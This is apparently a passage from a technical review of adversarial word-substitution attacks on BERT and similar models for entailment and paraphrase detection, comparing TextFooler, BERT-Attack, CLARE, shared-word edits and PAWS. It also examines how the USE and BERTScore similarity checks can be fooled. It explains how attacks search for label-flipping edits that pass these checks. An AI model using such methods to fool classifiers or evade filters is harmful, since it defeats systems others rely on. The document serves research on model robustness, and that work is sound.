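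The rest probably has more to do with the task. A hypothesis makes one short claim, and a single noun or verb often decides whether the premise supports it. A film review usually gives several signs of the writer's opinion, so an attack has to change more of them.

Adversarial examples for entailment also fool other models more often. Li, Ma and colleagues tested BERT-large on examples they had made against BERT-base, and it classified 86% correctly on IMDB but only 43% on MNLI. Jin and colleagues found a similar difference between IMDB and SNLI when they tested older networks on examples made against BERT. The models may share a weakness on entailment, but the same pattern would appear if many of the edits had changed the correct label.

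### Attacks on the premise

Li, Ma and colleagues ran both attacks on entailment pairs in two ways, editing either the hypothesis or the premise. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed in the edited sentence and the USE score.

| Dataset | Attack | Hypothesis edited | Premise edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | TextFooler | 4.0%, 18.5%, 0.45 | 20.8%, 33.4%, 0.54 |
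| SNLI | BERT-Attack | 7.4%, 12.4%, 0.40 | 16.1%, 9.3%, 0.55 |
| MNLI matched | TextFooler | 9.6%, 15.2%, 0.57 | 25.3%, 26.5%, 0.65 |
| MNLI matched | BERT-Attack | 7.9%, 8.8%, 0.55 | 11.9%, 7.9%, 0.68 |
| MNLI mismatched | TextFooler | 8.3%, 14.6%, 0.58 | 22.9%, 24.7%, 0.65 |
| MNLI mismatched | BERT-Attack | 7.0%, 8.0%, 0.53 | 13.7%, 7.1%, 0.69 |

BERT's accuracy stayed higher in all six comparisons when the attack edited the premise rather than the hypothesis. Li, Ma and colleagues say that BERT-Attack reduces accuracy to below 10% on average. The average is 9.3% using the hypothesis results for the entailment datasets, but 12.0% using the premise results.

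Premises are longer than hypotheses, averaging 18 words on SNLI by Li, Ma and colleagues' count, so each word may matter less. Their length also means that TextFooler's similarity check applies more often. MR sentences are about as long as the premises, so the check should apply to them about as often. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on MR, 4.0% on SNLI hypotheses and 20.8% on SNLI premises. Length and the check together might therefore explain less than half of the difference between hypotheses and premises, although the comparison is loose because MR is a different task with only two labels.

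Another likely reason is that premises contain details that don't affect the answer. In the SNLI pair about the boys' uniforms, for example, replacing "wash" or "hands" in the premise should make little difference. A six-word hypothesis has few such words. TextFooler changed about six words per SNLI premise, four times as many as per hypothesis. This may be because it often replaced several unimportant words before the predicted label changed, since it keeps any replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label even slightly.

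BERT may also rely partly on the hypothesis alone, for example if certain words are more common in contradictions. Editing the premise would leave those clues in place. The experiments here don't test this, but an attack on a model given only the hypothesis could.

Editing the premise instead of the hypothesis weakened BERT-Attack less than TextFooler. On matched MNLI, it left BERT's accuracy 4.0 points higher under BERT-Attack and 15.7 points higher under TextFooler. BERT-Attack's similarity scores rose by 0.13 to 0.16 when it edited premises, which is consistent with Li, Ma and colleagues' view that it benefits from the extra context. But TextFooler's scores also rose, by 0.07 to 0.09, although it doesn't use context to generate candidates and changed a larger share of the words. At least part of BERT-Attack's gain in similarity is therefore probably due to the premises' length.

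### CLARE's results

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared CLARE with both attacks under different conditions. For all the attacks, they applied a USE check to the 15 words around each edit and used only texts of up to 100 words. They also left punctuation in the texts because they had found that removing it made BERT easier to fool. For sentence pairs, all the attacks used CLARE's rules for which sentence and which words to edit.

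Besides MNLI, they tested QNLI, in which a model decides whether a passage from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. BERT's accuracy before the attacks was 84.3% on MNLI and 91.4% on QNLI. The table gives success rates, with USE scores in brackets.

| Attack | Yelp | AG News | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% (0.70) | 56.1% (0.69) | 59.8% (0.73) | 57.8% (0.72) |
| TextFooler with a fluency filter | 34.0% (0.73) | 23.1% (0.74) | 32.3% (0.77) | 29.2% (0.75) |
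| BERT-Attack | 71.8% (0.72) | 63.4% (0.71) | 82.7% (0.77) | 76.7% (0.73) |
| CLARE | 79.7% (0.78) | 79.1% (0.76) | over 88% | over 82% |

The last two figures are lower bounds because Li, Zhang and colleagues state that CLARE's success rate was more than 5.4 points above BERT-Attack's. They also report that CLARE had the highest similarity scores on all four datasets.

TextFooler did much worse here than in its own paper. Its success rate on MNLI was 59.8%, compared with 88.7% on hypotheses and 70.3% on premises in the earlier experiments. The premise figure is the fairer comparison, since the longer sentence is usually the premise. BERT-Attack's success rate hardly changed, from 86.0% on premises in the earlier experiments to 82.7% here, so its success evidently didn't depend on editing the words that the two sentences share.

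On AG News, the success rates of both attacks fell by about 25 to 31 points. AG News items are single texts, so the rules for sentence pairs can't have caused the drop. The extra similarity check and the punctuation are more likely causes, but Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't test them separately for these two attacks.

The fluency filter had an even larger effect. It used the language model GPT-2 to keep only the fifth of candidates that best fit the sentence. This roughly halved TextFooler's success rate on MNLI and QNLI and more than halved it on the other two datasets. Many of TextFooler's successes therefore depend on words to which a language model assigns low probability in that position.

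### Attacks from 2023 to 2026

Later attacks brought the success rate on entailment close to 100%. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) combines candidate replacement words from counter-fitted word vectors and from BERT, and keeps the ten most promising edited texts at each step of its search instead of one. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, it succeeded against BERT on 99.8% of SNLI examples, 99.5% of MNLI examples and 91.6% of IMDB reviews.

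Zhu and colleagues also ran five older attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack. All five succeeded more often on SNLI than on IMDB, so this pattern isn't specific to TextFooler.

With so little room left to raise success rates, some later work has tried to reduce the number of queries instead. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) first remove whole sentences to find the one that matters most, then rank the words inside it. Against DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, this method averaged 362 queries on IMDB with a 98% success rate, compared with 425 queries and 99% for the usual word-by-word ranking.

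DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, resisted the attacks better on IMDB, where they succeeded about 70% of the time, but on Yelp they succeeded at least 95% of the time. Belde and colleagues report similarities of about 0.9 for most IMDB attacks. They used a different sentence encoder, so these scores are not comparable with the USE scores above.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) seems at first to show a much more robust BERT. It introduces GAversary, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm. GAversary starts with a set of edited versions of a text, each with up to five replaced words. Over a limited number of rounds, it favours the versions closest to fooling the model, combines them in pairs and replaces more words. The paper compares GAversary with BAE and with A2T, a 2021 attack that ranks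 words by gradients and replaces them with near-synonyms.

| Attack on BERT | AG News: accuracy after | Words changed | USE score | MR: accuracy after | Words changed | USE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | – | – | 84.2% | – | – |
| BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 0.93 | 36.5% | 13.7% | 0.85 |
| A2T | 82.9% | 7.7% | 0.91 | 59.8% | 12.0% | 0.87 |
| GAversary | 73.2% | 12.3% | 0.88 | 19.5% | 20.7% | 0.84 |

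BERT still answered 73% to 83% of AG News examples correctly under attack, but only 20% to 60% of MR examples. The AG News results are weak evidence about entailment, which Singh and colleagues didn't test.

Singh and colleagues very probably ran BAE under a strict similarity threshold. Its success rate on AG News works out at 14.3%, almost exactly the 14.27% that Hauser and colleagues reported for TextAttack's version with a threshold of 0.936. Singh and colleagues also used TextAttack, so they probably kept its default settings. On MR, BAE's success rate against BERT was 56.7% in their study and 90.6% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Zhu and colleagues also used TextAttack but may well have set a looser threshold.

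GAversary has no similarity threshold or part-of-speech check, so strict constraints can't explain why it failed on most AG News items. Its limited search is a more likely reason. It used an average of 218 queries per item, compared with TextFooler's 357, and it chooses which words to replace at random instead of ranking them. TextFooler left BERT with only 12.5% accuracy on AG News, but it changed 22.0% of the words and its similarity score was 0.57. GAversary's result therefore doesn't show that BERT would keep 73% accuracy against every attack with a similarity of 0.88.

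Fooling BERT also seems to take more edits on AG News than on MR. TextFooler changed nine or ten words per news item and about three per MR sentence. News items tend to contain several nouns that point to the topic, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found that 64% of the words CLARE replaced on AG News were nouns. An attack that stops after a few changes will often leave enough of these nouns for BERT to get the topic right.

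On SNLI, the most recent results depend heavily on whether the attacker can see BERT's output scores or only its predicted label. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a score-based attack that reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.0% with an average of 13 queries. The hard-label attacks in *PivotAttack* (2026) succeeded on at most 26% of examples with a budget of 100 queries.

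## How do paraphrase detectors hold up?

Like an entailment model, a paraphrase detector reads two sentences as one sequence, but its label is itself a judgement of similarity. An attacker therefore has to consider two comparisons. A similarity threshold compares each edited sentence with its original, while the correct label depends only on how the two sentences in the pair compare with each other after the edit.

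It therefore matters whether an attack edits one sentence or both. One QQP pair asks in two ways why Christopher Columbus was considered a villain. Changing "villain" to "hero" in one question changes the correct label, because the two no longer ask the same thing. If the attack makes the change in both, the questions differ a lot from the originals but are still paraphrases of each other.

### The shared-word attack

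Shi and Huang (2019, revised 2020), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, built an attack that always edits both sentences. It picks one word in each sentence and replaces both with the same new word. What counts as a suitable pair of words depends on the label:

- In a pair of paraphrases, the attack can only replace a word that both sentences already contain.
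- In a pair of non-paraphrases, it can replace any two nouns, any two verbs or any two adjectives, so the sentences end up sharing a word that they didn't share before.

It leaves stop words alone in both cases.

One of Shi and Huang's examples starts with the paraphrases "What is ultimate purpose of life?" and "What is the purpose of life, if not money?" The attack replaces "purpose" with "measure" and "life" with "value" in both questions. BERT classifies the original pair as paraphrases with 99.4% confidence and the edited pair as non-paraphrases with 85.2% confidence. Another example starts with non-paraphrases, one about recovering a Gmail account and the other about the best school management software. The attack replaces "Gmail account" and "school management" with "credit score", and BERT then classifies the questions as paraphrases.

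The new word has to fit both sentences. Shi and Huang mask the two words and ask a pre-trained BERT to fill each gap, then multiply the two probabilities:

score(w) = M(w | first sentence, masked) × M(w | second sentence, masked)

M is the masked language model's probability for the word w. The product favours words that are at least plausible in both positions. A word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.0001 scores 0.00002, while a word with 0.01 in each position scores 0.0001, five times as much. The attack keeps the highest-scoring words as candidates for that pair of positions.

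To choose among positions and candidates, it uses beam search, as BeamAttack does:

1. It blanks out each replaceable pair of words in turn with a padding token, submits the results to the target model, and keeps the versions that give the correct label the lowest score.
2. It fills the blanks in those versions with each candidate word, submits them again, and keeps the best versions by the same standard.
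3. If the best version fools the model, it stops. Otherwise it goes back to the first step and replaces another pair of words, up to a fixed number of steps.

This makes it a score-based attack, like TextFooler. It has no similarity threshold, so only the rules about positions and the masked language model limit what it can change.

Shi and Huang ran it on 1,000 test pairs from each dataset, half of them paraphrases. The table gives BERT's accuracy with and without adversarial training, which adds edited pairs to the training data.

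| Dataset | Pairs | Training | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Full test set | Normal | 90.7% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| QQP | Sample, before edits | Normal | 89.0% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| QQP | Sample, after edits | Normal | 33.4% | 14.8% | 24.1% |
| QQP | Sample, after edits | Adversarial | 53.0% | 79.0% | 66.0% |
| MRPC | Full test set | Normal | 93.2% | 66.4% | 84.2% |
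| MRPC | Sample, before edits | Normal | 94.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| MRPC | Sample, after edits | Normal | 45.6% | 2.0% | 23.8% |
| MRPC | Sample, after edits | Adversarial | 81.0% | 93.0% | 87.0% |

The starting figures of 94.3% and 97.0% are higher than BERT's normal accuracy because Shi and Huang made non-paraphrases by combining the first sentence of one pair with the second sentence of another. The two sentences are usually unrelated, so BERT almost never mistakes them for paraphrases. The datasets' original non-paraphrases are harder, especially in MRPC, where BERT gets only 66.4% of them right.

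The attack succeeded on 74.4% of the QQP pairs and 75.5% of the MRPC pairs that BERT had originally classified correctly, assuming that the pairs BERT got wrong at the start stayed wrong. It succeeded more often on non-paraphrases (85.1% and 98.0%) than on paraphrases (62.5% and 51.5%). The overall rates are below TextFooler's 95.5% on SNLI, but the comparison means little because the two attacks make different kinds of edits under different constraints.

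Shi and Huang conclude from the results on non-paraphrases that shared words distract BERT from the differences in the rest of the sentences. The near-total collapse on MRPC probably also reflects the training data. MRPC pairs share many words and most are paraphrases, so BERT had seen few pairs that shared many words but were not paraphrases. Putting shared words into two unrelated sentences makes them look more like a typical MRPC pair.

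Shared words can't explain the errors on paraphrases, because the edited sentences have as many words in common as the originals. Perhaps BERT had partly memorised common topics, though Shi and Huang didn't test this. Questions about the purpose of life must be much more common on Quora than questions about the measure of value. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2020) mentions earlier work which found that models can exploit how often a sentence occurs in QQP.

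Two older networks, BiMPM and DIIN, did no better than BERT overall. On QQP, the edits reduced BiMPM to 11.1% and DIIN to 19.6%, compared with 24.1% for BERT. On MRPC, BiMPM fell to 1.7%, while DIIN, at 24.3%, was level with BERT.

### Do the edited pairs keep their labels?

The attack's rules probably keep the label correct, but they don't guarantee it, because replacing a word shared by two paraphrases can change how the rest of each sentence reads. For example, "if not money" is a passing remark in a question about the purpose of life. When the question is edited to be about the measure of value, the phrase makes it a request for an alternative to money, which really is a measure of value. A strict reader might say that the two edited questions are no longer equivalent.

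Shi and Huang therefore took 100 edited pairs per dataset that had fooled BERT, half of them paraphrases, and showed each to three crowdworkers. The table gives the share of pairs whose label matched the workers' majority vote.

| Pairs | Before edits | After edits |
|---|---|---|
| QQP paraphrases | 86% | 70% |
| QQP non-paraphrases | 98% | 88% |
| All QQP | 92% | 79% |
| MRPC paraphrases | 90% | 94% |
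| MRPC non-paraphrases | 100% | 82% |
| All MRPC | 95% | 88% |

The edited sentences were also somewhat less grammatical. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average grammaticality score fell from 2.48 to 2.15 for QQP and from 2.40 to 2.19 for MRPC.

These shares give a rough estimate of how many successes were real. On QQP, the attack fooled BERT on 278 paraphrases and 424 non-paraphrases that it had originally classified correctly. If 70% of those paraphrases and 88% of those non-paraphrases kept their labels, about 568 of the 943 originally correct pairs are genuine errors, or 60%. The same calculation for MRPC gives 65%. Each share comes from only 50 pairs, so these estimates could easily be off by several points. They may also be a little low, because the workers disagreed with the label on 14% of the QQP paraphrases before any edits. Even so, most of the attack's successes seem to be real.

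A similarity threshold would have been the wrong check here. A strict enough threshold would reject this edit, because "What is ultimate measure of value?" doesn't mean the same as "What is ultimate purpose of life?" The label is still correct, because it depends on whether the two edited questions match each other. A threshold can also accept an edit that makes the label wrong, if the edited sentence stays very close to the original but loses the one detail that made the pair paraphrases.

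Comparing the two edited sentences with each other would be a better check in principle, but it is hard to automate. A program that could reliably tell whether they still mean the same thing would be a better paraphrase detector than the model under attack. There is no obvious substitute for human readers in checking this kind of edit.

### Adversarial training against shared-word edits

For adversarial training, Shi and Huang generated edited pairs against the current version of the model and used them for about 10% of each training batch. BERT's accuracy on edited pairs rose from 24.1% to 66.0% on QQP and from 23.8% to 87.0% on MRPC. These gains are much larger than the roughly four points that Jin and colleagues found on SNLI after training on TextFooler's examples.

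Part of the reason may be that shared-word edits are more predictable. Every edited non-paraphrase is a pair of unrelated sentences edited to share a few words, and a model can learn to discount those words and rely on the rest. The QQP results fit this explanation, since accuracy rose by 64 points on edited non-paraphrases but only 20 on edited paraphrases.

The training slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs, from 91.0% to 90.1% on the full QQP test set and from 84.2% to 81.9% on MRPC's. Although BERT got much better at rejecting artificial non-paraphrases, its accuracy on MRPC's natural ones fell from 66.4% to 55.2%. How well the training works also depends on the model. BiMPM still got only 0.6% of MRPC's edited non-paraphrases right after the same training.

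### PAWS and word order

The shared-word attack suggests that BERT gives too much weight to the words two sentences share. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) went further in *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), using pairs that contain almost exactly the same words in a different order, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York".

QQP has few pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues counted about 1,000 pairs with identical sets of words, and only 20% of these were non-paraphrases. A model trained on QQP can therefore learn to treat questions with the same words as paraphrases, and few training examples will contradict this.

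To make new pairs, Zhang and colleagues label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, or as a person, place or organisation. A program then refills each position with a word of the same type from the sentence, so "New York" can swap with "Florida" but not with "flights". It uses beam search to find the most probable new sentence under a language model, and discards that sentence if it is much less probable than the original. Only about 3% of the candidates passed.

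Annotators then accepted, corrected or rejected each new sentence without seeing the original. Next, five raters judged whether the new sentence and the original were paraphrases, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed. This left 12,665 pairs in PAWS-QQP, the part built from QQP, and 31.3% of them were paraphrases. A second part uses sentences from Wikipedia. Swapping words in those sentences mostly produced non-paraphrases, so Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back.

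BERT-base trained on QQP correctly classified 90.5% of ordinary QQP test pairs but only 33.5% of the 677 pairs in the PAWS-QQP development set. Chen, Ji and Evans repeated the test in 2020 and got 32.94%, with an F1 score of 42.68. The only counts that fit both figures are 169 correct answers on 191 paraphrases and 54 on 486 non-paraphrases, so BERT labeled 89% of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases.

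Their simplest model, which uses only the words and two-word sequences that occur, scored 28.21% accuracy and an F1 of 44.01, the same as a model that labels every pair a paraphrase. BERT did less than five points better, even though its architecture accounts for word order.

BERT's 33% on PAWS is ordinary accuracy on a hard test set. It can't be converted into an attack success rate like TextFooler's, because nobody searched for pairs that would fool BERT in particular and there is no originally correct answer for an edit to overturn. The typical error is also the reverse of an adversarial example. Swapping two words in one copy of a sentence paired with itself usually changes the correct label from paraphrase to non-paraphrase, but BERT's answer stays the same. The formal definition of an attack requires the correct label to stay fixed, so it excludes this kind of failure.

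BERT can learn to handle these pairs. When Zhang and colleagues added the 11,988 PAWS-QQP training pairs to the QQP training set, BERT's accuracy on the PAWS-QQP development set rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs stayed at 90.5%. The simple word-counting model improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%, because it can't represent word order. BERT's initial low score therefore seems to come mainly from its QQP training data.

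Some of this learning carries over to other text. Zhang and colleagues tested DIIN on the Wikipedia pairs, using the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases. DIIN scored 46.0 after training on QQP alone, 70.5 with the PAWS-QQP pairs added, and 92.9 with Wikipedia pairs added.

BERT reached 90.4% accuracy on the Wikipedia pairs after training on them. In *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) translated some of these pairs into six other languages and trained a multilingual version of BERT on the original and translated data. It scored 93.8% in English and between 83.1% (Japanese) and 90.8% (French) in the others. It got 32 of the 2,000 test pairs wrong in all seven languages. Yang and colleagues found that most of these were hard or ambiguous and some were mislabeled. One pair is labeled as a paraphrase even though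 Sarah marries "Lea Thomas Wright Hill" in the first sentence and "Thomas Wright Hill" marries Sarah Lea in the second. Errors like this are too rare to explain a score of 33%.

PAWS covers only one way word overlap can mislead a model. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) targets the opposite case, sentences that mean the same thing but share as few words as possible.

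### Swapped and identical sentences

If one sentence is a paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true, so swapping the two should never change a detector's answer. The swap is an unusually clean test because it changes no words, so there is no need to check that each sentence kept its meaning. BERT can still fail it because its input marks one sentence as first and the other as second.

Chen, Ji and Evans found that swapping the two sentences in a pair changed BERT's answer on 3.7% of QQP pairs and 8.5% of MRPC pairs. Some of these changes must have corrected wrong answers, so an attacker who only swapped sentences would have a different, and probably lower, success rate. Training BERT on both orders roughly halved the QQP figure.

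They also paired sentences with themselves. BERT trained on QQP classified 2.4% of these identical pairs as non-paraphrases, and 7.4% when the sentences came from PAWS-QQP. It made no such errors on MRPC, and adding identical pairs to the QQP training data eliminated the errors there too.

BERT gave 31% of QQP's paraphrase pairs a higher paraphrase score than it gave one of the two sentences paired with itself. The score that guides a score-based attack is therefore a poor measure of how close two sentences are in meaning, even when BERT's final answers are mostly right.

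These error rates are much lower than the roughly 60% estimated for the shared-word attack. But the swap needs no search and changes neither sentence, so it gives a rough idea of how unstable BERT's answers are without a deliberate attack.

### Synonym attacks on QQP and MRPC

There are few results for paraphrase detectors under ordinary synonym attacks, which change one sentence and leave the other as it was. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on classification and entailment, and Li, Ma and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on the same tasks.

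The closest figures come from *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), which tests RoBERTa-base, a variant of BERT, on 1,000 examples per dataset. The attacks could change at most 10% of the words, or 30% on AG News. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and DBPedia contains short texts in 14 categories. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies.

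| Dataset | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 87.9% | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| AG News | 94.5% | 42.9% | 54.6% |
| DBPedia | 97.3% | 43.8% | 55.0% |
| BoolQ | 80.6% | 28.2% | 65.0% |

TextFooler was about as successful on MRPC as on AG News and DBPedia, so these figures aren't evidence that paraphrase detection is unusually fragile. They also can't be compared with the 95.5% on SNLI, because the target model is different and the cap on changed words weakens the attack. The 10% cap allows only two changed words in a 20-word MRPC sentence.

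BERT-Attack did worse than TextFooler on MRPC, leaving RoBERTa with 61.1% accuracy, a success rate of 30.5%. An attack that misspells words left it with 51.7% accuracy. The results don't include similarity scores, and they don't separate edits to the first sentence from edits to the second, or paraphrases from non-paraphrases. Replacing a word with a synonym in one sentence usually removes a word that the two had in common, so it should push a model towards "non-paraphrase". Paraphrases should therefore be easier to attack by editing only one sentence, whereas Shi and Huang's attack worked better on non-paraphrases.

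Adversarial training helped much less here than it did against shared-word edits. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler only from 41.5% to 42.1%, though it trained on small changes to the model's internal word vectors rather than on edited sentences. Fine-tuning the model to fill the gap in a sentence such as "The two sentences are ___" with "equivalent" or "different", instead of adding a new output layer, did slightly better. Accuracy was 44.8% under TextFooler and 68.8% under BERT-Attack, rising to 46.6% and 72.1% when this method was combined with adversarial training.

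*EFSG* (2020) also attacks only one side of an MRPC pair. It keeps one sentence fixed and uses an evolutionary search to generate a second one that BERT misclassifies, rather than editing an existing sentence. The generated sentence has no original, so a similarity score doesn't apply. The paper's results on adversarial training are mixed. When five retrained models were each tested on the MRPC sentences used to train the other four, they misclassified 45%, but in another test they misclassified none of the sentences generated against the original BERT.

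For QQP, comparable figures for TextFooler or BERT-Attack are even harder to find, although AdvGLUE, a benchmark of human-checked edited examples, includes a QQP part. Recent attack papers have done little to fill this gap. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments on sentence-pair classifiers used only SNLI and MNLI, as did the sentence-pair tests in *PivotAttack*.

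## What does the similarity score measure?

The similarity score is a proxy for human judgement of whether an edit has kept a text's meaning. It usually comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a neural network from Google.

### Sentence vectors and cosine similarity

USE turns a text into a list of 512 numbers, called a sentence embedding or sentence vector. The aim is that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. *Intelligent Translation Memory Matching and Retrieval with Sentence Encoders* (2020) gives the usual way to compare two such vectors, a and b:

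cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Are Classes Clusters?* (2021) describes two versions of USE. One is a transformer, like BERT, and averages its word vectors into a sentence vector. The other first averages the vectors of single words and two-word sequences, then passes the result through a simpler network. This second version is less accurate but faster, because the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the sentence length. The training data for both included Wikipedia, news, discussion forums and SNLI, so the encoder that scores edits to SNLI hypotheses was trained partly on SNLI.

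The STS benchmark tests such scores against people's similarity ratings of sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues give USE's correlation with the human ratings as 0.782, which accounts for about 61% of the variation in them, compared with 0.865 for a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task. But nobody chose those pairs to mislead the encoder, whereas an attack tries many edits and keeps only those that pass the similarity check.

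### Cosine and angular similarity

*Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), the paper that introduced USE, converts the cosine c into an angular similarity:

angular similarity = 1 − arccos(c) / π

The arccos function turns the cosine into an angle in radians. Google's researchers found that the angle-based score did better than the plain cosine on STS tasks. Angles also obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between texts A and C is never larger than the angle from A to B plus the angle from B to C.

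The missing division by π in TextFooler's program creates a third scale.

| Cosine | Angle | Angular similarity | Without the division by π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.980 | 11.5° | 0.936 | 0.80 |
| 0.878 | 28.6° | 0.841 | 0.50 |
| 0.800 | 36.9° | 0.795 | 0.36 |
| 0.500 | 60.0° | 0.667 | −0.05 |
| 0.200 | 78.5° | 0.564 | −0.37 |
| 0.000 | 90.0° | 0.500 | −0.57 |

A threshold of 0.5 can therefore allow angles up to 28.6°, 60° or 90°. For TextFooler the limit is 28.6°, which is equivalent to a cosine threshold of 0.878 or an angular similarity threshold of 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841.

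Differences in scale have confused comparisons between attacks. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) describes TextFooler's threshold of 0.5 as lower than the cosine of 0.8 required by TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with synonyms. When both are converted to cosines, TextFooler's threshold is higher.

A correctly converted threshold accepts exactly the same edits, because a larger cosine always means a smaller angle. Published averages are harder to convert, and their scale isn't always certain. Jin and colleagues call their score a cosine similarity, but if their program also used the faulty formula for the reported averages, the 0.45 on SNLI would correspond to a cosine of roughly 0.85, a much smaller change than a cosine of 0.45 would indicate.

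### BERTScore

USE compresses each text into one vector and compares the vectors, whereas BERTScore compares the texts token by token. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to evaluate machine translations and image captions by comparing them with human-written reference sentences.

A model such as BERT first gives every token a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. With x for the original and x′ for the edited text, the formulas are:

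- Recall R = the average, over the tokens of x, of the highest cosine with any token of x′
- Precision P = the average, over the tokens of x′, of the highest cosine with any token of x
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

BERTScore allows for synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues give the example of the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". Two older measures, based mainly on matching words, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore can match "foreign" with "imported".

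An optional weighting makes rare words count more. A token's weight is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so a word that appears in every sentence has a weight of about 0.

Raw BERTScores occupy a narrow range, so a score of 0.8 may not indicate much similarity. To make the scores easier to read, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues calculated the average score, b, for a million pairs of random sentences and rescaled each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.80, for example, a raw score of 0.96 would become 0.80, and a raw score of 0.83 would become 0.15.

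Averaging over tokens makes small edits hard to detect. Suppose an edit replaces one of eight tokens, the new token's best match has a cosine of 0.6, and the other seven still match perfectly. Recall is then (7 + 0.6) / 8 = 0.95, whether or not the replaced word determined the correct label.

### Short texts

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT with and without the USE check. Each cell gives the result with the check, then without it.

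| Dataset | Similarity score | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.65 → 0.58 | 16.7% → 14.8% | 166 → 131 |
| IMDB | 0.86 → 0.82 | 6.1% → 4.0% | 1,134 → 884 |
| SNLI | 0.45 → 0.44 | 18.5% → 18.3% | 60 → 57 |
| MNLI matched | 0.57 → 0.56 | 15.2% → 14.5% | 78 → 70 |

Removing the check lowered the score by 0.07 on MR but by only 0.01 on the two entailment datasets. Jin and colleagues attribute this difference to USE being less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of under about 20 words.

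USE does seem to react to edits in short texts, because a score of 0.45 after one or two changed words is very low if it is a cosine. The problem would have to be that good and bad replacements get similar scores. The experiment doesn't really test this, since removing the check barely changed the attack on SNLI. Without it, TextFooler changed almost the same share of words and used only three fewer queries. If it made mostly the same edits both times, any measure would have given similar averages. The check may also have skipped most of the hypotheses because they are so short, and that alone could explain the SNLI result.

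On longer texts, the check changed which words the attack used. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" when the check was off. With the check on, it used "affective" instead and also changed "faces" to "face". "Affective" is closer in meaning, but neither version is good English.

### The number of changed words

Jin and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the share of words changed and the similarity score. The r-squared, the share of variation in one quantity that the line accounts for, was 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for entailment. They took this as a sign that both quantities are useful measures of how much an attack alters a text. It could equally mean that the similarity score adds little to a count of the changed words.

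The evidence is thin, however, because Jin and colleagues' tables contain 15 pairs of averages for classification (three models on five datasets) and nine for entailment. The entailment points fall into two groups, with about 18% of words changed on SNLI and 14% to 15% on MNLI, so the line mostly reflects the difference between the two datasets. SNLI hypotheses are also shorter, which may lower their similarity scores.

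The similarity score also depends on the choice of words. On IMDB, TextFooler changed a third fewer words without the USE check, but the score still fell. BERT-Attack changed fewer words in SNLI hypotheses than TextFooler did, but its similarity score was lower. For one attack across several datasets, however, the score largely follows the number of words changed.

### Opposite meanings

A text can keep a high score even if the edit reverses its meaning. Morris gives an SNLI example with the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side". Changing the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down" still gives a USE cosine of 0.93. The target model correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction, but an attack that used the score as its only check would count this as a success.

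In another of Morris's examples, a review says that a film "may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs" but that young science fiction fans will hate it. Replacing "please" with "displease", "love" with "hate" and "young" with "old" gives a cosine of 0.92. Both examples would pass a threshold of 0.878.

BERTScore can also be high for sentences with opposite meanings. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) compared "The project was a complete success, exceeding all expectations" with a version in which the project was a complete failure that fell short of all expectations. The USE cosine was 0.82 and the BERTScore F1 was 0.96.

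Antonyms fit the same contexts, and the rest of the sentence stays the same, so USE and BERTScore have little information to distinguish the two texts. Sultana and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which BERT handled antonyms, negation, numbers and names poorly. Those findings apply more directly to BERTScore than to USE, because BERTScore uses vectors from BERT or a similar model.

### Drift from the original

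TextFooler's check has another weakness that even a perfect encoder would not fix. The text of Jin and colleagues' paper describes comparing each candidate with the source sentence, but their pseudocode, like TextAttack's version, compares it with the sentence as it stood just before the latest edit. The total change can therefore keep growing even if each edit is small.

The triangle inequality shows how far the text can drift. If every edit can move the sentence vector by up to 0.5 radians, the limits after several edits are:

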